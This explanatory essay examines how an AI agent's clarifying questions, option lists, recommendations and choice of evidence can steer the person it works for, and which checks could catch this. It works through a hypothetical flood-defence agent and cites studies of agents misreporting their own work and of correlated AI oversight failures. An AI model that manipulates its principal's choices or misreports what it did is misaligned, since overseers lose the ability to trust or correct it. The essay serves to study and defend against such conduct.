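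Some participants answered a written survey, and others answered a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to a chatbot that asked the same questions but used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had told it to agree with the participant and elaborate, so it praised people for confirming false details. The table shows how many of the five false details participants later remembered as true.

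| Questioning | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that responded to answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions caused some of the memory errors by themselves, and the chatbot's agreement added more. The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot was small enough to be chance. After a week, the people nobody had questioned made more mistakes, so the gap between them and the responsive chatbot's users shrank from about 26 points to 16. The experiment shows that a chatbot can distort people's memories when instructed to agree with them, but not how often ordinary assistants do this. It also concerns memories, which can be checked against a video. If a leading question gives the principal a wish for a wetland, there may be no record to check it against.

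### Options and recommendations

People often need a list of options before they can answer. *Wizard of Shopping* (2025), which describes a method for generating conversations between customers and a sales assistant, recommends including examples in clarifying questions because customers may not know what is available. But a list can also keep people from considering options it leaves out. *Flippi* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that is allowed to suggest only features of products on its own platform. This keeps customers from asking for things they can't buy there, but they may never learn that another shop sells what they want. Similarly, a principal who is asked "high wall or low wall?" may not realise that a wetland is possible.

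Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought government departments used such lists deliberately. In a memoir excerpt, Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he writes that a department forced to offer choices will typically present "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". The preferred option usually comes second, so a president who knew nothing could please every department by always picking Option Two. Nixon took the job of defining the alternatives away from the departments and, according to The New York Review of Books, gave it to Kissinger.

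The flood agent could do the same by offering three plans: do nothing, build a high wall on private farmland, or demolish every house by the river. Any three plans leave out 4,093 of the 4,096. Even if the agent has to include its own favourite, it can choose the other two in about 8.4 million ways. A "none of these" option would help a principal who suspects that a better plan is missing, but finding out what it is would take another question.

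A recommendation makes one option the easiest to accept. A principal too busy to compare the options will end up with the recommended one, much as they would with a pre-ticked box. They may also have good reason to follow the recommendation if the agent knows more than they do.

Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, show that an assistant can use recommendations to serve its own aims. In their model, the assistant repeatedly divides the remaining items into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value to them. A recommendation divides the items into one item and all the rest. Suppose four flood plans are worth 90, 50, 20 and 10 points to the user, and the assistant prefers the plan worth 50. If it recommends that plan first, the user compares 50 with the average of the others, which is 40, and accepts. If the assistant had asked the user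 to choose between the plans worth 50 and 90, the user would have picked the one worth 90.

The assistant in the model doesn't know what the user values, so the same recommendation may persuade one user but not another. Banchio and colleagues calculate that its best policy is to recommend items in a partly random order until the user accepts one. With n items, this guarantees that the assistant does at most 1/(n − 1) worse, by its own standards, than if it had known everything. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares an assistant without this randomness to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, which persuades some customers while others ignore him. The user always makes the final choice, which limits the assistant's power. But the model's users don't consider why the assistant recommended a particular item, and a suspicious principal might hold out for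 the plan worth 90.

In an experiment with shoppers, described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and two co-authors (2026) secretly made a random fifth of the products "sponsored". According to Science to Startup's summary, people chose a sponsored product 61.2 percent of the time when a language model promoted it in conversation, compared with 22.4 percent when it had a traditional placement in search results. Most of them did not notice the steering, and labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce it. The language model could argue for the products as well as recommend them, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a recommendation.

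*MAESTRO* (2026), a design for assistants that combine conversation with a screen of options, instructs the assistant not to introduce comparisons the user hasn't asked for or turn a tie into a recommendation. This keeps the assistant from swaying an undecided user, but it also stops the assistant from mentioning, unasked, that one of two tied plans would flood a neighboring village.

### Choosing which truths to find out

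An agent can also steer an answer by choosing which facts to gather, even if it reports them honestly to a principal who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30 percent probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report everything he finds. By designing the investigation well, he can get a conviction 60 percent of the time.

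The same calculation applies to an agent that asks for permission. Suppose the flood agent wants to fell the old trees because they block its machines. The principal thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the riverbank will collapse unless the trees are removed, and will agree if and only if a survey raises that estimate to at least 50 percent. The agent chooses the type of survey, and the principal knows how reliable that type is and sees the true result.

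The best survey for the agent always reports danger when the bank is dangerous, but also reports danger in three out of seven cases when the bank is safe. Out of 100 cases, the bank is dangerous in 30 and safe in 70. The survey reports danger in all 30 dangerous cases and in 70 × 3/7 = 30 of the safe ones. After a report of danger, the probability that the trees must be removed is therefore 30/60, or 50 percent, so the principal agrees.

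| Survey | Principal says yes | Wrong yes | Wrong no | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The agent's choice | 60 of 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The agent's survey leads to twice as many approvals as a perfect survey would. The principal reads 100 truthful reports and makes the right decision 70 times, no more often than if they had refused every time without a survey.

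A principal who needs stronger evidence is harder to steer. If they say yes only when the probability of danger is at least t, and it starts at p, the agent can get approval in at most a fraction p/t of cases. Someone who thinks felling the trees needlessly is nine times as bad as keeping them wrongly needs a probability of 90 percent, so if it starts at 30 percent, the agent can get a yes in at most a third of cases (0.3/0.9). But if the principal already thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the trees are dangerous, and needs only 50 percent, the agent does best to order no survey.

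Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide a result once he has it. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if he can withhold results, provided he chooses publicly how much to find out and can prove what he reveals. A real principal may have less protection than the judge, because they may not know how the agent chose its evidence. If the principal took every report of danger at face value, the agent could choose a survey that always reported danger and get a yes every time. However, few agents could find a survey with exactly the error rate they wanted, and an agent could more easily choose which engineer to consult or which records to search.

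### How persuasive AI systems are

In practice, people also have trouble judging the facts they receive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders. In the first of four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the policies and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

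The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

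The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and the conversations about policies lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a single clarifying question would probably have less effect. But a principal reading an agent's questions is in a similar position to the participants, because the agent can attach dozens of claims to a question and the principal has little time to check them. The AI's advantage was also larger with people who knew less about the issue, and agents often ask about things the principal knows little about.

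When the researchers contacted the participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection to a principal whose agent acts on the answer immediately, because the agent will already have felled the trees by the time the principal may change their mind.

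### When framing becomes manipulation

Every question is framed somehow. The disease problem has to mention survivors, deaths or both, and a list of options has to put one first. A test for manipulation therefore can't require neutrality, and has to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence in some other way.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argued in 2026 that there may be no principled line between counsel and manipulation. People's goals are partly unsettled and can change with anything they learn. He thinks we call influence manipulation when a person's action seems to come from someone else's free will instead of their own. But every decision has earlier causes, including surroundings and biology, and the better an AI system can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really theirs. He adds that people tend to say "counsel"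 for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't.

Byrnes considers several tests and finds none good enough for his purpose. One compares what the person wants now with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. He objects that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. A defender of the test could reply that learning that a wetland needs more land changes the principal's plan, not what they ultimately care about. This reply works for much of what a clarifying question covers, but not when the principal forms a preference while answering.

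Another test is whether the AI is trying to bring about a particular decision. Byrnes thinks this matches people's intuitions well, but he rejects it because an AI that explains difficult ideas has to care what its listener comes to believe, and beliefs affect desires. That objection is weaker for clarifying questions. The flood agent should care whether the principal understands what diversion would do to the next village, but it doesn't need to care whether they say yes or no. It could be hard to tell from outside whether an agent meets this standard. HumanAgencyBench's test of value manipulation, for example, doesn't check whether a model's questions favour one answer.

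Other researchers compare the AI's influence with a benchmark. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that an AI system should influence people's views as a deliberative poll would. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens with different opinions discuss a policy, and researchers measure their views before and after. A poll could suit the flood order, since the whole town has to live with the result, but few orders justify one. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* for comparing AI with whatever it replaces. By that standard, asking the principal a slanted question about diversion may still be better for them than diverting the water without asking. But the comparison only tests whether the question does harm, and a manipulative question can pass that test.

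A more direct test is whether the principal would still accept the framing after seeing the alternatives. Presenting the two gambles separately clearly fails this test, since everyone who saw the combined totals rejected the pair that most people had chosen separately. The riverbank survey also fails if a perfect survey was available at the same price, because the principal would have chosen the perfect one. This is true even though the agent told no lies and the principal knew how the survey worked. The disease problem is harder to judge, because someone who sees both versions can tell that the programmes are the same, but not which of their two answers to keep.

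The test also has to use the principal's judgment from before the question influenced them because, as Byrnes points out, a brainwashed person would be happy to have been brainwashed. If the agent writes the alternatives, it can put its own wording between two absurd ones, as Kissinger's departments did with their policies, and the principal will probably endorse it.

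## What could check an agent's choice of questions, and what each check costs

A check on the agent's questions works only if something other than the agent controls part of what the principal sees, such as the subject of a question, its wording, or the list of choices behind it. Most checks also take attention that the principal could have used to answer more questions.

The table shows several checks applied to the flood order. In this example, the default is permissive, the agent would rather not ask about diversion, and the principal has time for five questions.

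| Check | Plans still open | Does diversion come up? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | No |
| Principal fixes some questions in advance | 128 | Yes, if the principal thought of it beforehand |
| Agent chooses three questions, chance chooses two | 128 | In two cases out of nine |
| Two questions in two wordings each, and one in a single wording | 512 | No |
| One open question, then four yes-or-no questions | Usually 256 or fewer | If the principal thinks of it |
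| Five questions and a list of the agent's other choices | 128 before any objections | If the list is honest and the principal reads it |
| Second system chooses two of the five questions | 128 | If the second system thinks of the village |

### Questions the principal fixes in advance

If the principal writes the questions before giving the order, the agent can't leave out an awkward question or slant its wording. Four fixed questions would leave the agent only one to choose, as with a standing rule about harm. A fixed list could also serve as the standard questionnaire that the counterfactual remedy needs.

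The drawback is that fixed questions may not fit the order. A question about floodwater is useless when the order is to book a flight, and each useless question leaves twice as many plans open as a useful one would. A more general question, such as "May I make anyone outside the town worse off?", fits more orders, but the agent decides which plans it applies to.

Fixed questions can be worth testing because people reuse them. In 2012, the Scottish government proposed asking voters "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections in the UK, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to test the question. According to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, the company interviewed 203 people and held group discussions with 62 more over four weeks. Participants found the question easy to understand, but many on both sides thought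 "Do you agree" leaned towards yes. Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which was on the ballot in 2014.

*Would Scots vote for indy?* (Sceptical Scot, 2021) describes how three political scientists later measured the effect of the wording by randomly giving 2,837 Scottish respondents one of three questions. The Herald (2021) reports that support for independence was just over 50 percent with "Do you agree" and about 48 percent with the 2014 question. It was below 45 percent when the choice was to remain in the United Kingdom or leave it. The difference between the highest and lowest figures was only just statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much difference Ipsos made by dropping "Do you agree". An earlier poll by Michael Ashcroft, reported in the New Statesman, found a similar pattern, with 39 percent support when people could agree or disagree with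 independence and 33 percent when the alternative was remaining in the United Kingdom.

Ipsos' *How much does the referendum question matter?* argues that wording probably won't change the result when most people already know how they will vote, and that testing is mainly useful for making sure voters understand the question and trust the result. *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* found that ballot wording can change votes, but less so when people have basic information from a campaign. The flood principal has heard no campaign about diversion, so wording may affect them more than it affected Scottish voters. Nobody would recruit 265 people to test a question for one order, but a company whose agents ask thousands of users the same question could.

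Zheng and colleagues used screening that took less work in their experiment on everyday decisions. GPT-5 wrote 54 questions, and two researchers rated them and kept the best 18. Each question gave a benefit and a drawback for both options. Screening can make a question fairer, but it doesn't make people check the plan that follows. People who answered these questions still checked less than those who answered none.

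### Questions drawn at random

Suppose the agent chooses three questions, and a separate program draws two from the other nine features. The five answers still leave 128 plans open. If the agent wanted to hide one feature, the program would have a 22 percent chance of drawing it. If the agent wanted to hide both diversion and demolition, the chance of drawing at least one would be 42 percent, but the chance of drawing both would be only 1 in 36.

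Drawing questions at random deprives the principal of two well-chosen questions whenever the agent is honest. Suppose answers about two of the nine features are worth 10 points each and answers about the other seven are worth half a point each. An honest, competent agent would ask about the two important features and gain 20 points. Two random questions would gain 5.2 points on average, only 4.2 more than an agent that avoided the important features would gain. On these figures, random draws leave the principal better off only if the agent would otherwise avoid the important features more than 78 percent of the time.

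That calculation leaves out what the principal learns about the agent. If the agent hides diversion in ten similar orders, there is a 92 percent chance that a random draw raises the question at least once. One draw doesn't prove that the agent hid anything, because an honest agent also has to leave most features out. But the principal can compare the answers over many orders, and if the random questions keep mattering as much as the agent's own, the agent is choosing badly, whatever its reasons.

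Random draws work less well when the list is longer. If the agent lists 40 features and chooses three, each of the other 37 has a 2/37 chance of being drawn, or about 5 percent. An agent could exploit this by listing the colour of the brick, the pattern and the mortar as separate features of the pumping station's facing. The draw must therefore use a list that the agent cannot pad. This argument rests on arithmetic alone, as there seem to be no published experiments in which people answered an agent's randomly drawn questions.

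### The same question in two wordings

An agent could ask "Should the riverside road close?" and later "Should the riverside road stay open?" A principal who says yes to both has misread a question, responded to the wording or clicked without thinking. The check helps detect habitual approval, because someone who says yes to everything contradicts themselves.

It also catches random mistakes. If each answer independently has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the two answers agree 82 percent of the time, and they are right in 98.8 percent of those cases. When they disagree, the agent should treat the feature as one it never asked about, or ask again.

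This check leaves many more plans open than asking each question once. Two questions checked in this way use four of the five places and leave 1,024 plans open. The fifth place can settle one more feature, leaving 512, but five single questions would have left 128. The check also does nothing about features the agent leaves out, since both wordings concern a feature the agent chose to raise.

One person who answers both wordings may also remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. A group can avoid this by giving each wording to different members, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the disease problem. Twenty people per version would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as theirs, which was 50 percentage points. But the Scottish experiment had over 900 people per version and could barely detect a difference of about five points. A town could run such a test by surveying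 its residents, while a council of seven would miss all but the most extreme effects.

### Open questions before any options

A principal who has just read "high wall or low wall?" may not think of a wetland. The agent can avoid this by first asking an open question, such as "What do you want from the flood defences, and what must not happen?"

How much an open question settles depends on the principal's reply. If they reply "Don't knock down any houses and don't send the water to anyone else", that settles two of the twelve features, and four more yes-or-no answers leave 64 plans, all acceptable. If they reply "Don't waste money", that may settle none of the features, and four more answers leave 256 plans. An open answer also takes longer to give than a yes, and the agent has to interpret it.

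People sometimes need a specific question to discover what they want. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who is building a website for reviewing scientific papers. The tool, Aporia, asks whether the site should hide reviewers' names from authors. The question reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers, and he adds this as a comment. Starting with an open question and allowing comments on the later ones would cover both people who already know what they want and people who need a specific question, though comments also take time.

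Designers could instruct the agent to bring up options and harms the principal may have missed. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes that AI advisers point out alternatives when a user presents a decision as having only two options, and that they raise important harms openly, as a separate point, even if the user hasn't asked. Under such a rule, the flood agent would mention the next village.

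The proposal's author wrote several high-stakes scenarios and compared the desired advice with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often went straight to detailed analysis and seldom questioned how the user had framed the decision. The author spent only a couple of days on this and calls the conclusions very tentative. The rule also leaves the agent to judge which harms are important enough to mention.

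### A list of the choices the agent made without asking

Agents often make choices without telling anyone. In one case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to share notes with someone the user hardly knew. The agent kept the default setting, "Full Access". A list of the choices the agent made without asking would have included this setting.

For the flood order, the list would have seven lines, one for each feature the agent didn't ask about. At ten seconds a line, the principal could read it in a little over a minute and stop at "Floodwater will go towards the next village". Reading the list takes much less attention than answering seven more questions, and the principal doesn't have to think of the village unprompted. With 40 features, the list would have 35 lines and take about six minutes to read, and the agent could put the diversion near the end, between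 the mortar and the gauge data, where it would be easier to miss. The principal also has to get the list before the work begins, because some of the work, such as felling trees, can't be undone.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent that searched the web had answered questions correctly. They used two interfaces. One showed the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and the other also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

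| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48, which could easily be chance. The rise in false confidence was larger, though it also comes from few people. Green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, since they reflected the agent's own assessment of whether it had met each one, which could be wrong. The new interface changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show what a plain list of assumptions would do. Several participants wanted to edit the assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that asking about every such decision would overburden people, so they recommend better ways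 to display the decisions that don't justify a question.

Aporia lets programmers edit decisions about software in this way. It shows its yes-or-no questions five at a time, because people in early trials felt overwhelmed by more, and gives reasons for both answers. It keeps the answers in a permanent record, where the programmer can change them or add decisions that the tool never asked about. It also turns each decision into tests of the finished program. In a study of 14 programmers, Kasibatla and colleagues found that participants understood the finished code more accurately with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. But the record omits any choice that neither the tool nor the programmer raised.

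A list also depends on honest reporting, and agents' reports on their own work leave out a great deal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with software logs from 5,851 real programming sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many actions are routine, such as opening a file, so leaving them out need not mislead anyone. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A principal who approved a wetland on the town's land might then read that it was built there, even if the agent had built it on a farm.

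*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents required to review a fixed set of files left at least one completely unread in 67.9 percent of test runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of the reports on these runs were misleading, because they claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a subtler fault, in which an agent reports a real action but overstates what it showed. One agent tested part of a program with a stand-in for the real connection and then assured the user that the program would start normally, but the program froze the next time the user tried it.

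Software logs can expose a false claim about an action more easily than a failure to mention a choice. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a related result, that a test can expose an agent that falsely claims it can distinguish two situations. An agent that can distinguish them but claims otherwise can behave exactly like one that can't, so no test of its behaviour will reveal the difference. A flood agent that left diversion off the list could similarly claim that it had never noticed the village.

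### Giving the drafting to someone else

Governments have long had to decide who writes the question when the people in charge want a particular answer. In some American states, the sponsors campaigning for a measure write its title, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot title*. In the UK, the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires an outside body, the Electoral Commission, to consider the wording of a referendum question and publish any views on whether it is intelligible, but Parliament makes the final decision. The Law Society of Scotland reported that the Commission tested the yes-or-no question proposed for the referendum on European Union membership, found that some people thought it biased, and recommended another. In 2016, voters instead chose between "remain" and "leave".

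California leaves the drafting to an interested party and lets courts review it, though they intervene only in clear cases. The attorney general, an elected party politician, writes a label of up to 75 words for each measure on the ballot. *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) describes a label which said that a measure would restrict political donations by unions. A judge replaced "restricts" with "prohibits" because the measure banned direct donations to candidates. When the state legislature wrote the label for its own measure on elections, a court ordered "change" in place of "reforms", which suggests an improvement.

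Elmendorf and Spencer also looked for political bias in labels going back to 1974. About ten students per label read a neutral description of the measure and then judged the label. The results pointed slightly towards partisan drafting, but the difference could have been chance. Whether students supported a measure was a better predictor of whether they thought its label biased. So complaints from users would be a poor guide to whether an agent's questions are slanted.

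For an AI agent, the outside drafter could be a second AI system, which would use none of the principal's attention. *PsyProbe* (2026), a design for a counselling chatbot, includes such a component, which receives the chatbot's draft reply, the recent conversation, a ranked list of what the chatbot still needs to learn about the user, and a set of possible questions. It can keep, replace or remove the question in the draft, or add one. A similar component could replace "brick or concrete?" with a question about diversion.

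Some evidence suggests that a second system can improve what an agent tells its user. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote replies by eight other models. The share of unusable replies fell from 52 to 36 percent, and human annotators confirmed the improvement on a smaller sample. The rewriting model could see the record of the agent's work, so it could explain names and add details that the agent had left out. The test covered replies rather than clarifying questions, and it measured whether people could use the replies, not whether the replies steered them.

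### When the second system makes the same mistakes

Most of these checks depend on something the agent wrote. The random draw needs a list of features, the published list contains only what the agent discloses, and the second system may see only the agent's account of its plans. If that account leaves out where the water goes, the second system can improve the question about brick but has no reason to ask about the village.

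A second system that sees the engineering drawings or the full work record could find more, but it may overlook the same things as the agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

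A rough calculation shows what this could mean for the flood order. Suppose each of two systems overlooks the village with probability p, and the correlation between their oversights is r. Both overlook it with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10 percent and the oversights are independent, both systems miss the village 1 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, that rises to 2.8 percent. With a correlation of 0.77, it rises to 7.9 percent, so the second system would hardly help. The correlation for features missing from a list could be higher or lower than the correlation for forecast errors.

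Choosing a system from another developer helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or underlying design, but also when they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

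Similar systems may also share preferences. In one test from *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to estimate a quantity, and said they would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The models' values influenced their estimates, although the donation did not affect the right answer. If two systems both favour wetlands, the second may see nothing wrong with the first one's slanted question.

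People can reduce these problems by giving the second system the order and the drawings, and having it write its own questions before it sees the agent's. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models tend to reason from false assumptions built into a question. If the second system were instead asked to improve "Which end of the riverside road should we close first?", it might polish the wording and keep the assumption that the road will close.

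If several systems propose questions, they shouldn't vote on which ones to ask. For 98.4 percent of the questions in the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but voting discarded many of those answers. Only one system has to mention the village, as long as its question reaches the principal. But if 15 systems propose questions and only five can be asked, someone still has to choose among them.

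People with different interests may notice what similar AI systems miss. Before work begins, the town could send the drawings to the next village's council and ask for objections. The principal would have to read only the reply, and the agent would not control what the council looked for.
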